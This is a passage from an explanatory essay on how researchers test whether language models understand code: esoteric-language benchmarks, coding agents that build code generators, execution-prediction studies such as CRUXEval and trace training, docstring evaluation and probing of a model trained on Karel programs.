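Adding two numbers that a user types in is much harder, because the program receives them as characters. The character "5" arrives as the number 53, and a space as 32. Given the input "5 7", a program that reads two characters and adds them computes 53 + 32 = 85, the code for the letter U. A correct program has to find where each number ends, handle minus signs, work with numbers above 255 and turn the result back into characters.

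The benchmark has 80 problems, 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. The easiest include adding two numbers and reversing a string, and the hardest include finding the longest rising sequence in a list. Each problem has six tests, and a program must produce exactly the right output on all of them.

Sharma and Chopra tested five models: GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every prompt included documentation for the language. In some runs, the prompt also included three solved examples. In others, the model could revise its program up to five times after seeing its results and the correct output for each test. Two other versions added a second model role, either to criticize the code or to plan the solution.

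In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems, and Qwen and Kimi solved 79. These were the best results in the esoteric languages, across all models and all five methods:

| Language | Problems solved, out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 9 | 11.2% |
| Brainfuck | 5 | 6.2% |
| Shakespeare | 2 | 2.5% |
| Unlambda | 1 | 1.2% |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0% |

All the solved problems were at the easiest level. The three worked examples raised the average score by at most 0.8 percentage points. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with earlier work on Pyth, a compact relative of Python, where examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. They attribute the difference to a model being able to use its knowledge of Python in Pyth but having nothing similar to build on in Brainfuck. Repeated attempts helped a little, but not enough to change the result. GPT-5.4's score on Befunge-98 rose from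 5.0% with one attempt to 8.8% with eight.

The mistakes differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs were valid code, and GPT-5.4 often seemed to recognize the right method but translated it badly. In the other three languages, 70 to 100% of its programs failed before they could start.

On the March 2026 project page for *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra wrote that code generation "relies on training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". The revised paper is more careful and mainly describes a failure to transfer problem-solving skills to unfamiliar languages. This describes the results better, because a model that solves all 80 problems in Python evidently has methods for solving them, wherever it got them.

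The score of zero for Whitespace may partly reflect the test. An interpreter (the software that runs a program) is supposed to ignore visible characters in Whitespace as comments, and Sharma and Chopra describe the language that way. But according to their error analysis, the interpreter rejected programs for containing visible characters. Models often added an English introduction or formatting marks. The spaces and line breaks in these additions could have broken the program anyway, but an interpreter that rejected visible characters would have made success even less likely.

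The paper's appendix lists the three solved examples in the Whitespace prompts as benchmark problems, although the main text states that the examples did not reveal solutions to test problems. If the appendix is right, a model could have solved three problems by copying, but no model solved any of them. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' software could represent and reproduce a correct Whitespace program, but failure to copy an answer given in the prompt would still probably reflect trouble with invisible text more than trouble with reasoning.

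### What changed when the models could run code

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems. The agents could write files, run programs and keep their work from one problem to the next. They worked through all 80 problems in a fixed order, with unlimited trial runs and up to three submissions per problem. They never saw the inputs or expected outputs of the six tests that decided whether a program passed. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

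These are the numbers of problems that each agent solved:

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Total out of 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 319 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 278 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 212 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 79 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 36 |

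In the earlier study, GPT-5.4 had solved at most nine of the Befunge-98 problems and none of the Whitespace problems. As an agent, it solved every problem in both languages. When the researchers repeated each session twice, no agent's score in any language varied by more than two problems.

Tools alone did not ensure high scores. Kimi and Haiku had the same opportunities to run and revise their programs but remained near zero in three of the four languages. The best coding agent reported on the March project page reached only 13.8% on Brainfuck.

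The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it by hand, a strategy that Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. The instructions did not suggest this. On the problem of adding two integers in Brainfuck, Opus first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six tests.

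A stripped-down generator might look like this:

```python
class BF:
    def __init__(self):
        self.code, self.cell = "", 0

    def go(self, target):
        step = target - self.cell
        self.code += ">" * step if step > 0 else "<" * -step
        self.cell = target

    def move(self, a, b):
        self.go(a); self.code += "[-"
        self.go(b); self.code += "+"
        self.go(a); self.code += "]"
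```

The variable `cell` records the program's position in memory, and `go` writes the arrows needed to reach another cell. The command `move(0, 3)` writes `[->>>+<<<]`, which adds the number in cell 0 to cell 3 and sets cell 0 to zero. An agent with this function no longer has to count arrows. It can build copying, comparison and arithmetic from such functions and reuse them in later problems. To find the least common multiple of two numbers, for instance, Opus planned to combine multiplication with a greatest common divisor method from an earlier problem.

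If a model writing Brainfuck by hand chose each character correctly 99.99% of the time, it would write all 24,500 characters without a mistake only about 9% of the time. A skilled person could probably write a much shorter program, but any long Brainfuck program has the same problem, because one missing arrow makes everything after it use the wrong cells. Once the agent has debugged a generator, the generator counts the arrows correctly every time.

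The choice of Python didn't matter much. GPT-5.4 solved 79 Brainfuck problems with generators in Python, 77 in JavaScript and 79 in Rust. Opus solved 64, 63 and 55. But when the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved only 29 Brainfuck problems and Opus 27. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that generators were an important cause of the agents' success. The size of the effect is less certain because the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' command-line access. The agents normally used the command line to test their programs too, so some of the drop may have come from less testing.

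Sharma and colleagues write on their project page that the agents solved the Whitespace and Shakespeare problems without building a generator. This is wrong for Whitespace according to the paper's appendix, since Opus wrote an 84-line translator before attempting the first problem. The translator turned readable commands such as "push" and "add" into spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare is a better example of direct writing, because its programs consist of ordinary words and the strong agents could write them without a generator.

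### Understanding Brainfuck or avoiding it

A sceptic could object that the agents passed a test of unfamiliar languages by turning it into a test of Python. Once an agent has a good generator, most of the remaining problems require the same thinking as in Python, where these models were already known to be able to solve them. The reference card in the Brainfuck instructions also supplied short patterns for clearing, moving and copying a cell. People have been writing compilers that produce Brainfuck for years, so an agent may have remembered the idea. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect the training data of the strongest models.

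On the other hand, a working generator has to contain the rules of the language. The function `move` is correct only if its author has worked out what the brackets do and which cell the program will be in when the loop ends. We would normally think that someone who wrote a working translator from Python to Brainfuck understood Brainfuck very well, probably better than someone who had written a few small programs by hand. Programmers almost never write machine code directly, and we don't take this as a sign that they don't know what their programs do.

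An experiment with weaker agents helps to separate having the idea from being able to use it. The researchers gave three agents written advice based on Opus's work, such as to treat Python as a compiler and to store large numbers as separate decimal digits. In another condition, the agents also received a small library of code. For Brainfuck, this included functions for managing cells and doing decimal arithmetic, and for Befunge-98 it was a simulator for testing programs. Neither version contained solutions to any of the problems. The results, out of 80, were:

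| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made little difference, so the weaker agents were not failing just because they hadn't thought of the strategy. The hard step was building the parts, which requires the most exact knowledge of how Brainfuck behaves. So Sonnet's score of 64 with the library is weaker evidence of understanding Brainfuck than Opus's 64 without the library.

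The agents could also have reached a working generator by trial and error, with only a partial idea of why its parts were correct, but more trial runs did not help them equally. Opus improved on both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the limit of three runs per problem was raised and then removed, while Haiku stayed near zero throughout. An agent has to interpret an error before it can learn from it. In a transcript from a related session, Opus identified two causes of a generator's failure, numbers too large for one cell and missing minus signs, and then redesigned how the generator stored numbers.

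So the strategy seems to show that the agent understands the language's individual rules and how they combine. It is not evidence that the agent can keep track of thousands of Brainfuck symbols unaided, which people can't do either. Whether using a generator avoids the question depends on what the researcher wants to measure. It is a good answer if the aim is to test whether a model can work out an unfamiliar system and use it correctly. To measure how well a model reasons without outside help, the researcher has to take the tools away and accept that the task will then also test accuracy over very long texts.

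### What the original low scores measured

The models solved almost all the same problems in Python, so the original low scores can't have come mainly from an inability to work out how to solve them. The remaining explanations are the models' unfamiliarity with the languages, the difficulty of the languages and the lack of tools.

Sharma and Chopra emphasized unfamiliarity and linked the type of error to how little code exists in each language. The agents' results don't fit this explanation very well. Whitespace has far fewer projects on GitHub than Brainfuck, but every agent did better in Whitespace. Shakespeare has the fewest, but five of the six agents solved more problems in it than in Brainfuck. Sonnet solved 56 in Shakespeare and 12 in Brainfuck.

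A likelier explanation for this order is that Brainfuck is harder to use. Whitespace and Shakespeare have built-in instructions for reading whole numbers and multiplying them, while a Brainfuck program has to build both operations from steps that add or subtract 1. The number of projects on GitHub can't be the main reason models do better in some of these languages than in others, though unfamiliarity still matters, because a model that had seen millions of Brainfuck programs would presumably write them better.

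The lack of tools clearly contributed to the low scores. One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the benchmark's problems to show that the documentation was sufficient, but could run programs in the interpreter while working. The models in the original study got results back from the interpreter in only some of the runs, and at most five times per problem. The study didn't compare them with people working under the same limits, so a score of 11.2% doesn't show that models reason worse than people would.

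Other differences between the two studies probably mattered too. Even without generators or a command line, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems in the agent study, compared with at most five in the original study. It had up to three submissions, could build on its earlier work, and was warned that confusing characters with numbers was the most common mistake. The agent study's instructions for Shakespeare also warned that "You are 72." is invalid, because the language has no direct way to write a number. That exact line appears in a sample solution in the original paper. If the original documentation contained the same mistake, it would have misled the models about one of the most basic parts of the language.

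The agents' 80 results in each language aren't independent. An agent that builds good tools early can reuse them in dozens of later problems, while one that doesn't will fail most of those problems for the same reason. This may exaggerate the differences between agents. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real repair tasks in Python, were within 6.6 percentage points of one another, while their average scores in the four esoteric languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Still, Kimi scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.4 scored 78.2%, so success in a familiar language was evidently a poor predictor of how well these agents would do in an unfamiliar one.

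Sharma and colleagues suggest inventing a language that no model could have seen. Inventing two might be even more useful, one with built-in arithmetic like Whitespace and one as minimal as Brainfuck. Both would be equally unfamiliar, so any difference in a model's scores would have to come from the difficulty of the language.

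## Predicting what a program will do

The agents that solved the Brainfuck problems could run each program to see what it did, but people who understand a short program can sometimes predict its output without running it. Someone who wrote the odd-elements function should be able to look at the list 8, 3, 5, 7, 9 and work out that the function returns 14, because the even positions hold 8, 5 and 9, and only 5 and 9 are odd.

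Execution prediction tests whether a model can work out what a program returns for a given input without running it. The model has to apply the program's rules to particular values, so it can't succeed by translating English into Python. Remembered solutions are also less useful. A popular function may appear on hundreds of web pages, but its result for a randomly chosen list probably doesn't appear on any of them. Running the program gives the right answer, so checking a prediction is as easy as checking code with unit tests.

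Most teachers would be suspicious of a student who handed in a correct function but couldn't say what it returned for a short list. Similarly, if a model can write working programs but can't predict what they return, the programs are weaker evidence that it understands them.

### The MBPP experiment

Austin and colleagues tried this in 2021 with their largest model, which had 137 billion parameters. They used MBPP's reference solutions, not programs that the model had written. The model gave one answer per question, at temperature 0, and the answer had to match the real output exactly. The prompt contained different combinations of the code, the English description and two examples of the function's inputs and outputs:

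| What the prompt contained | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Code | 16.4% |
| Description | 17.6% |
| Code and description | 15.6% |
| Examples | 27.2% |
| Description and examples | 28.6% |
| Code and examples | 28.8% |
| All three | 24.6% |

A program's code fully determines its output, but a description or two examples may not. Yet the model did no better with the code than with the description, and adding the code to the description and examples made its predictions slightly less accurate. Austin and colleagues concluded that the model was "in some sense not really 'reading' the source code". The model seems to have guessed from the pattern in the examples.

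In another test, the model had to predict two outputs of the same function with only the code in the prompt. It got both right 8.6% of the time, about half as often as it got a single one right. A model that could follow the code would usually get both right or neither. When this model got one right, it got the other right about half the time, which is roughly what guessing would achieve on functions that return only True or False, although other functions must have contributed to the result too.

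Fine-tuning on a small set of 5,236 execution questions raised the score only from 16.4% to 20.8% when the prompt contained only code, and didn't improve it when the prompt included examples.

This led Austin and colleagues to see a large gap between what the models were doing and understanding. The gap looks largest when the model's 16.4% success rate at predicting outputs is compared with the 59.6% of MBPP problems it solved within 80 attempts. But only about 17% of its individual programs succeeded, which is almost the same as its rate for predictions. Even this comparison is rough, since a program had to pass three tests and a prediction had to be right only once. The better argument for a gap is that seeing the code didn't help the model predict outputs.

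### Tracing without paper

People also make mistakes when they trace code in their heads. Most people understand long multiplication but couldn't multiply two four-digit numbers without writing anything down. A loop that updates three variables ten times is about as hard to keep in mind. Even professional programmers who understand their code often use a debugger, a tool that shows the value of each variable as a program runs.

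The 2021 model was in a similar position. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a model that has to answer immediately can't do more computation for a longer loop. The 2021 model's wrong answers are therefore weak evidence that it didn't know what the individual lines meant.

The comparison with people is only a partial excuse, though. Most MBPP functions are short, and many need little working out. A person would also surely do better with both the description and the code than with the description alone, at least on the shorter functions. In people, tracing code and understanding it do seem to be connected. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard) cites research on novice programmers that linked accurate tracing to the ability to explain code.

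A fairer test would use short programs and let the model write down its working.

### CRUXEval

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long, with two tasks. In output prediction, the model receives a function and an input and states the result. In input prediction, it receives a function and a result and has to find an input that produces that result. Any input that does so counts as correct.

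Gu and colleagues used Code Llama, an open language model from Meta, to write the functions. They gave it the name of a built-in Python operation on text, lists or dictionaries (tables that store values under names). Code Llama then wrote a function that used the operation, along with five inputs for the function. This produced about 102,000 functions and 489,000 pairs of inputs and outputs.

Most of these were unsuitable, so Gu and colleagues kept only functions of 75 to 300 characters that finished within two seconds and always gave the same result. They also excluded functions with decimal numbers or difficult arithmetic, because they didn't want to test calculation. They then picked 800 of the remaining functions at random. They thought a good programmer could solve each one in about a minute without writing anything down, but they didn't measure this.

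Here is one of the output questions, slightly condensed and with different variable names:

```python
def f(word):
    trimmed = word.rstrip("a")
    return trimmed.rstrip("e")
```

One function removes every "a" from the end of a text with `rstrip("a")`, then every "e" from the end of the result with `rstrip("e")`. Given "xxxxaaee", the first step changes nothing because the text ends in "e". The second step removes the two e's, so the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the function had removed the e's first and the a's afterwards.

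This is an input question:

```python
def f(text):
    string = ''
    for char in text:
        string += char + char.lower()
    return string
```

GPT-4 had to find the input for which a function returns "llaallaakk". The function writes each character of its input twice, the second time in lowercase, so taking the first character of each pair gives the correct input, "lalak". GPT-4 answered "LAK", which would produce "LlAaKk".

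GPT-4 was the best of the 20 models in the first tests. When the models had to answer immediately, GPT-4 got 63% of the outputs and 67% of the inputs right, while the best open models got only 44% and 47%. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's scores to 81.9% and 74.8%. Outputs probably improved more because a model can find an output by carrying out the lines in order, but finding an input often means working backwards.

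Training a model to write code didn't necessarily help it predict what code does. WizardCoder, a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, compared with 53.7% for the original, but it did no better than the original on CRUXEval. Among models without this kind of fine-tuning, though, those with higher HumanEval scores generally did better on CRUXEval too.

Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts at 54 of the 800 output questions. In one of them, a function takes two texts called `prefix` and `s` and returns `str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`. This call removes `s` from the start of `prefix`, the reverse of what the names suggest. GPT-4 instead predicted the result of removing `prefix` from the start of `s`, a mistake I suspect many programmers in a hurry would also make.

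### The same model with and without working

Models trained to reason at length now answer nearly all the output questions correctly. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, measured 94.1% for DeepSeek-R1. When they fed the result of one CRUXEval function into another, the score fell to 79.1%. If the model's mistakes on the two functions were independent, it should have scored about 89%, so chaining them seems to have caused some extra errors. Adding a third function made no further difference.

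*CWM* (2025) provides the best comparison of predicting a program's output with and without written reasoning. It presents Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team. The model correctly predicted 66.6% of CRUXEval's outputs when it had to answer immediately and 94.3% when it could reason first. Reasoning eliminated about five-sixths of its errors on the same questions, so most of the errors it made when answering immediately did not come from misunderstanding what the lines of code do.

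This means a low score for immediate answers can't establish a lack of understanding. The 2021 model might not have improved as much, though. Code World Model had a lot of practice at reasoning, and in the CRUXEval tests step-by-step reasoning didn't help the smaller Code Llama model at all.

### Training on execution traces

Code World Model also learned from execution traces, which record the value of each variable after every line that runs. Here is a trace of the loop from the first section, which adds up the odd values at even positions, for the list 5, 8, 7, 1. It leaves out the steps that change nothing:

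| Line that runs | `value` | `total` |
|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | | 0 |
| `for value in lst[::2]` | 5 | 0 |
| `total += value` | 5 | 5 |
| `for value in lst[::2]` | 7 | 5 |
| `total += value` | 7 | 12 |

Meta's team trained a model on traces of more than 120 million Python functions. A trace records how a program's variables change as each line runs. Ordinary code doesn't contain this information, so traces supply much of what Bender and Koller's Java learner lacked. The model can predict a program's output by writing a trace line by line and taking the answer from the end. It got 87.7% of CRUXEval's outputs right this way, using fewer than half as many tokens as when it reasoned in ordinary language.

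To find out what the traces contributed, the team trained smaller models, with eight billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. They tested each one on CRUXEval and, after some further training, on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified:

| Extra training data | Outputs predicted | Inputs predicted | Repairs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
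| Code changes and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and recordings of coding agents | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding the traces raised output prediction scores by 29 points but barely changed software repair scores, where the difference between 18.6% and 18.4% is one problem out of 500. At least in models of this size, learning to predict what code does was not enough to make them better at fixing it.

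A less surprising explanation for part of this is that a coding agent can run the program it is repairing, so it has less need to predict the result. Repairs also depend on finding the right file and interpreting a bug report, which training on traces doesn't teach. Having the model write short functions without tools would be a fairer test, and early evidence from that setting suggests a small benefit. When Austin and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model on execution questions, its solve rate on MBPP was 3.6 percentage points higher than after fine-tuning on program writing. Their eight-billion-parameter model didn't benefit.

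The traces also helped the model much less with predicting inputs than with predicting outputs. Traces always run forwards, and the model seems to have learned mainly to run code forwards. Someone who had gained a better general grasp of Python would probably have improved more at working backwards from outputs to inputs.

### When the text itself is hard to see

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined the errors Code World Model still made when it wrote traces. The main problem was text, which made up 46% of the correct outputs in CRUXEval but 73% of the wrong answers.

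Rahmani then built programs by nesting simple functions. On numbers, lists and other non-text data, the model got every answer right even with five functions. On text, it got 75% right with two functions and only 25% with five. Rahmani had chosen text functions that the model got right about 95% of the time on their own, so if its mistakes had been independent, it would have got about 79% right with five.

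The likely cause is that the model reads tokens instead of individual characters, and its software can divide the same characters into different tokens depending on what surrounds them. On its own, "-." is a single token. But the software divides "a-.-.b" into "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b", so the token for "-." never appears. When a program had to split this text at "-.", the model failed to find where to split it.

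This explanation fits the errors well, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. It used only ten programs for each of the other kinds of data, and the text functions may have been harder in other ways. Still, it suggests some caution about examples like GPT-4's mistake with "xxxxaaee", because a model can misread the end of a text without misunderstanding `rstrip`. Gu and colleagues also suspected that tokens caused some of GPT-4's errors.

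Rahmani found a different problem in long programs where every line shuffled the values of a few variables, for example by giving `a` the value of `b`, `b` the value of `c` and `c` the value of `a`. The model's accuracy collapsed after 64 lines, mostly because it copied the next line of the program incorrectly. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model could work out what each line did, and it was still 90% accurate after 128 lines.

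### Real programs and intermediate values

CRUXEval's functions are short and artificial. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026) presents a harder test, with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most of the programs are contest solutions, and the rest are textbook algorithms and one routine from a software library. Each case has four questions. Two are about the program's final output, one for an input that leads to a shorter run and one for an input that leads to a longer run. The other two are about the values of certain variables during the longer run, at a point inside a loop and just after the loop ends.

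One of the programs, slightly condensed, is:

```python
cnt0 = cnt1 = 0
ans = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        dp0, dp1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        dp0, dp1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    ans += dp1
    cnt0, cnt1 = dp0, dp1
print(ans)
```

The shorter input is 00110, which takes five passes through the loop. The longer input is 01 repeated 501 times, which takes 1,002. A solver could carry out every pass or use a shortcut. On this input, the passes that read a 0 add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000 to `ans`, and each pass that reads a 1 adds 2. The total is 500 × 501 + 2 × 501, or 251,502. Finding the shortcut arguably takes more understanding than following every step, but both methods give the same answer, so accuracy alone can't show which one a model used.

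The models had no tools and couldn't run code. These are the results for the four models with a high level of reasoning, and for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning reduced to a minimum:

| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
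| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |

Reasoning made an enormous difference here too. Without it, DeepSeek and Qwen answered almost none of the questions about variables correctly.

With reasoning, all four models did well on the shorter runs and much worse on everything else. The longer inputs also produced larger numbers and sometimes made the program take different paths, so the length of the run may not be the only cause. The questions about variables required several values at once in a fixed format, and one wrong value made the whole answer wrong. Chen, Bucur and colleagues say that their results don't isolate the effect of length or show how the models keep track of values.

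The hardest program was the library routine, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of the 120 questions about it, and the other models answered none. A person would presumably have to write out a great many steps to answer these questions, so they are poor evidence about understanding. The 93% on shorter runs is more informative, because it shows that the best model in the test could follow most real contest programs on small inputs, which is far beyond what the 2021 model could do.

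### Which programs models misread

If models and people found the same programs hard, that might suggest they read code in a similar way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) tested whether common measures of complexity predict a model's mistakes. They showed each model a program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the output was right. They then tried to predict the model's successes from about 300 features of the code, such as its length and number of branches.

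The predictions were scored by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The complexity measures reached only 0.63, while a small neural network that read the code, input and output directly reached 0.86.

Mächtle and colleagues take this as evidence that models read code differently from people. But they didn't test any people, and measures such as program length may not predict human mistakes very well either. The neural network's better score is also hard to interpret. Most of the models were much better either at recognizing right outputs or at rejecting wrong ones, so the network could have predicted many of their mistakes just by identifying which of the two a question required.

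Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, found that complexity had a much stronger effect. They sorted 300 functions into three levels by how many branches they had and how deeply the branches were nested. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 correctly predicted 93.5% of the outputs at the lowest level and 52.8% at the highest. The accuracy of a smaller Code Llama model fell from 87.0% to 47.2%.

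These models are fairly old, and they had to answer without working through the steps first, which is when a complicated function should cause the most trouble. All the functions at the highest level also came from two harder collections, so they probably differed from the other functions in more than the number of branches. In the October 2026 study, which allowed most of the models to reason, programs with more branches were not consistently harder.

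Esfahani and colleagues also asked questions in plain English about 60 of the functions, such as what a function is for or what one of its variables does. At the highest level, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 answered 15 of 20 correctly, a better rate than for predicting outputs. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model can correctly describe what a function is for and still make mistakes when working through its execution.

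### Describing a program in words

A natural way to test whether someone understands a program is to ask them to explain it. OpenAI's Codex team tried this in 2021 with Codex-D, a version of Codex that writes docstrings. They trained it on the same practice problems as Codex-S but put each solution before its description.

Unit tests can't check whether a docstring is correct, because docstrings don't affect what code does, so the team graded ten docstrings for each of the 164 HumanEval problems by hand. They accepted a docstring only if it described the code accurately and specifically enough to define it. They judged 20.3% of the docstrings correct, and 46.5% of the problems had at least one correct docstring. Under similar conditions, 32.2% of the programs Codex-S wrote from docstrings were correct.

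It's hard to say whether this means Codex was worse at explaining code than writing it. A person reading a docstring may notice a missing detail that seven or eight tests would not catch. The training data was also poor because programmers often write careless docstrings, and one that Codex-D generated was "I just found this function online".

Codex-D often left out an important detail, such as a requirement to give the answer to two decimal places. It also sometimes invented a task based on the function's name but unrelated to the code, which suggests that it had used little of the code.

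Descriptions are hard to check automatically because they can be true but too vague. "Returns the sum of some of the numbers in a list" is true of the odd-elements function, but also of many other functions. A researcher could have a second model write the function from the description and then run the usual tests. But the second model might happen to fill in the missing details correctly, or make a mistake even when the description is good.

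Researchers can instead ask a question with a fixed answer, so that checking stays automatic. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) had models judge whether programs written for APPS problems were correct, on the theory that someone who fully understands a task can recognize a wrong solution. In the simplest version, the models labeled each program as correct, unable to start or faulty in some other way. GPT-4o chose the right label 84.3% of the time, but always choosing "faulty" would have scored 81.2%. Models that could solve a problem often misjudged other solutions to it. The models tested are now more than two years old, and finding a subtle fault in someone else's program can be harder than writing a new program.

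### Looking inside the network

All of these tests rely on a model's answers. A model might keep track of what a program does while writing it and still make a mistake when reporting the result. It might also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Jin and Rinard therefore looked for signs of a program's meaning in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

They used Karel, a simple teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version had an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles, and five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, and pick up a marker. There were no loops or conditions, so the robot carried out each instruction once, in order.

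Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each one on five random grids. The training text contained the five starting grids and the five final grids, followed by the program, but not the grids in between. For the program "move, turn left, move", the text would include the grids showing where the robot started and finished, but not the grids after the first move or the turn.

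They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict the next token in this text. By the end of training, it could write a working program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

To look for the missing steps, they used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. As the model wrote each instruction, a probe predicted which way the robot would be facing at that point, how far it would be from its starting position and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The best probe scored 82.3% on average for these three facts. Its score rose during the second half of the model's training, as did the share of programs that worked.

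Recall of the training data is unlikely to explain all of this. The training programs had at least six instructions, but some test tasks needed fewer, so the model couldn't have seen those shorter programs as complete examples.

### Separating the model's knowledge from the probe's

A more serious objection is that the probe, rather than the model, may have worked out the robot's position. If the model's internal activity contains only a list of the instructions so far, a probe trained on thousands of examples could learn what the instructions do and calculate the position from that list. In that case, the result would not show that the model had learned what the instructions do.

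To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions without changing the model or its programs. In one version, they swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right". In another, they gave all five instructions different meanings; for example, "turn right" moved the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would go under the new rules and trained new probes to find this information in the same internal activity as before.

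If the activity contained only a list of instructions, the new rules should be about as easy for a probe to learn as the old ones. If the model had already worked out where the robot was under the real rules, a probe for the new rules would be at a disadvantage. The new probes did do worse:

| Type of probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
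| Small network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The gap is larger for the simpler probes. We would expect this if the model had done most of the computation, because a simple probe can't compute much.

The largest drops call for some caution, because the changed rules may simply have made the robot's direction harder to follow. Under the real rules, two of the five instructions turn the robot, but when Jin and Rinard changed all five, four did. Swapping left and right is a cleaner comparison because it mirrors the robot's path unless an obstacle gets in the way, but its effect is only about 2 to 6 points. A mirror image is also easy to work out from the original, so a small effect is compatible with the model having tracked the robot.

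Jin and Rinard also report that the activity contained information about instructions the model hadn't written yet, but the evidence for this is weaker. The best probe predicted the robot's situation two instructions ahead with a score of 77.3%. Assuming that the situation would stay the same would have scored 75.6%, and this assumption beat the probe for one instruction ahead.

The experiment is still good evidence against the claim that a model trained only to predict text can't learn anything about what programs do. It is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument, because the training text included the results of running each program, and they accepted that such information could provide some grounding.

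A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To check whether the model uses it, researchers can alter the internal activity and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Jin and Rinard describe an earlier experiment that did this with a model trained on the board game Othello. When researchers edited the model's internal record of the board, it chose moves that suited the edited position. In a similar test with Karel, researchers could change the model's record of the robot's direction halfway through a program and see whether the model wrote a different turn.

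Larger models are harder to probe. In Karel, a probe has to find only three facts, and every instruction has one fixed effect. A Python program can have dozens of variables, and a model that has read much of the internet could represent what a function does in many ways, including by recognizing a familiar algorithm without following its steps. A probe for variable values alone could miss this kind of understanding.

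## Programs as answers to questions outside programming

Most of the tests so far have used lists, text and numbers, which a program can work on directly. Researchers have also asked models to write programs about walkers, acids and bicycles, to find out whether code can show that a model understands things outside programming.

### Word problems

Austin and colleagues made an early test of this kind, MathQA-Python, from an existing collection of mathematical word problems. Each problem came with a solution written in a small special-purpose language, and they translated these solutions into Python. They dropped 45% of the problems because the solution didn't produce the stated answer. This left 23,914 problems, including 1,883 for testing.

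In one problem, two people start walking toward each other at 4 p.m. They are 15 km apart and walk at 2 and 3 km per hour, and the question is when they will meet. With the numbers 4, 2, 3 and 15 stored as `n0` to `n3`, the largest model wrote:

```python
t0 = n1 + n2
t1 = n3 / t0
answer = n0 + t1
```

The answer is 7. To write this program, a model has to know that two people walking toward each other close the gap at their combined speed, which is a fact about walking and not about Python. But the check is weak because it uses only one set of numbers. The meaningless program `answer = n0 + n2`, which adds a time to a speed, also gives 7.

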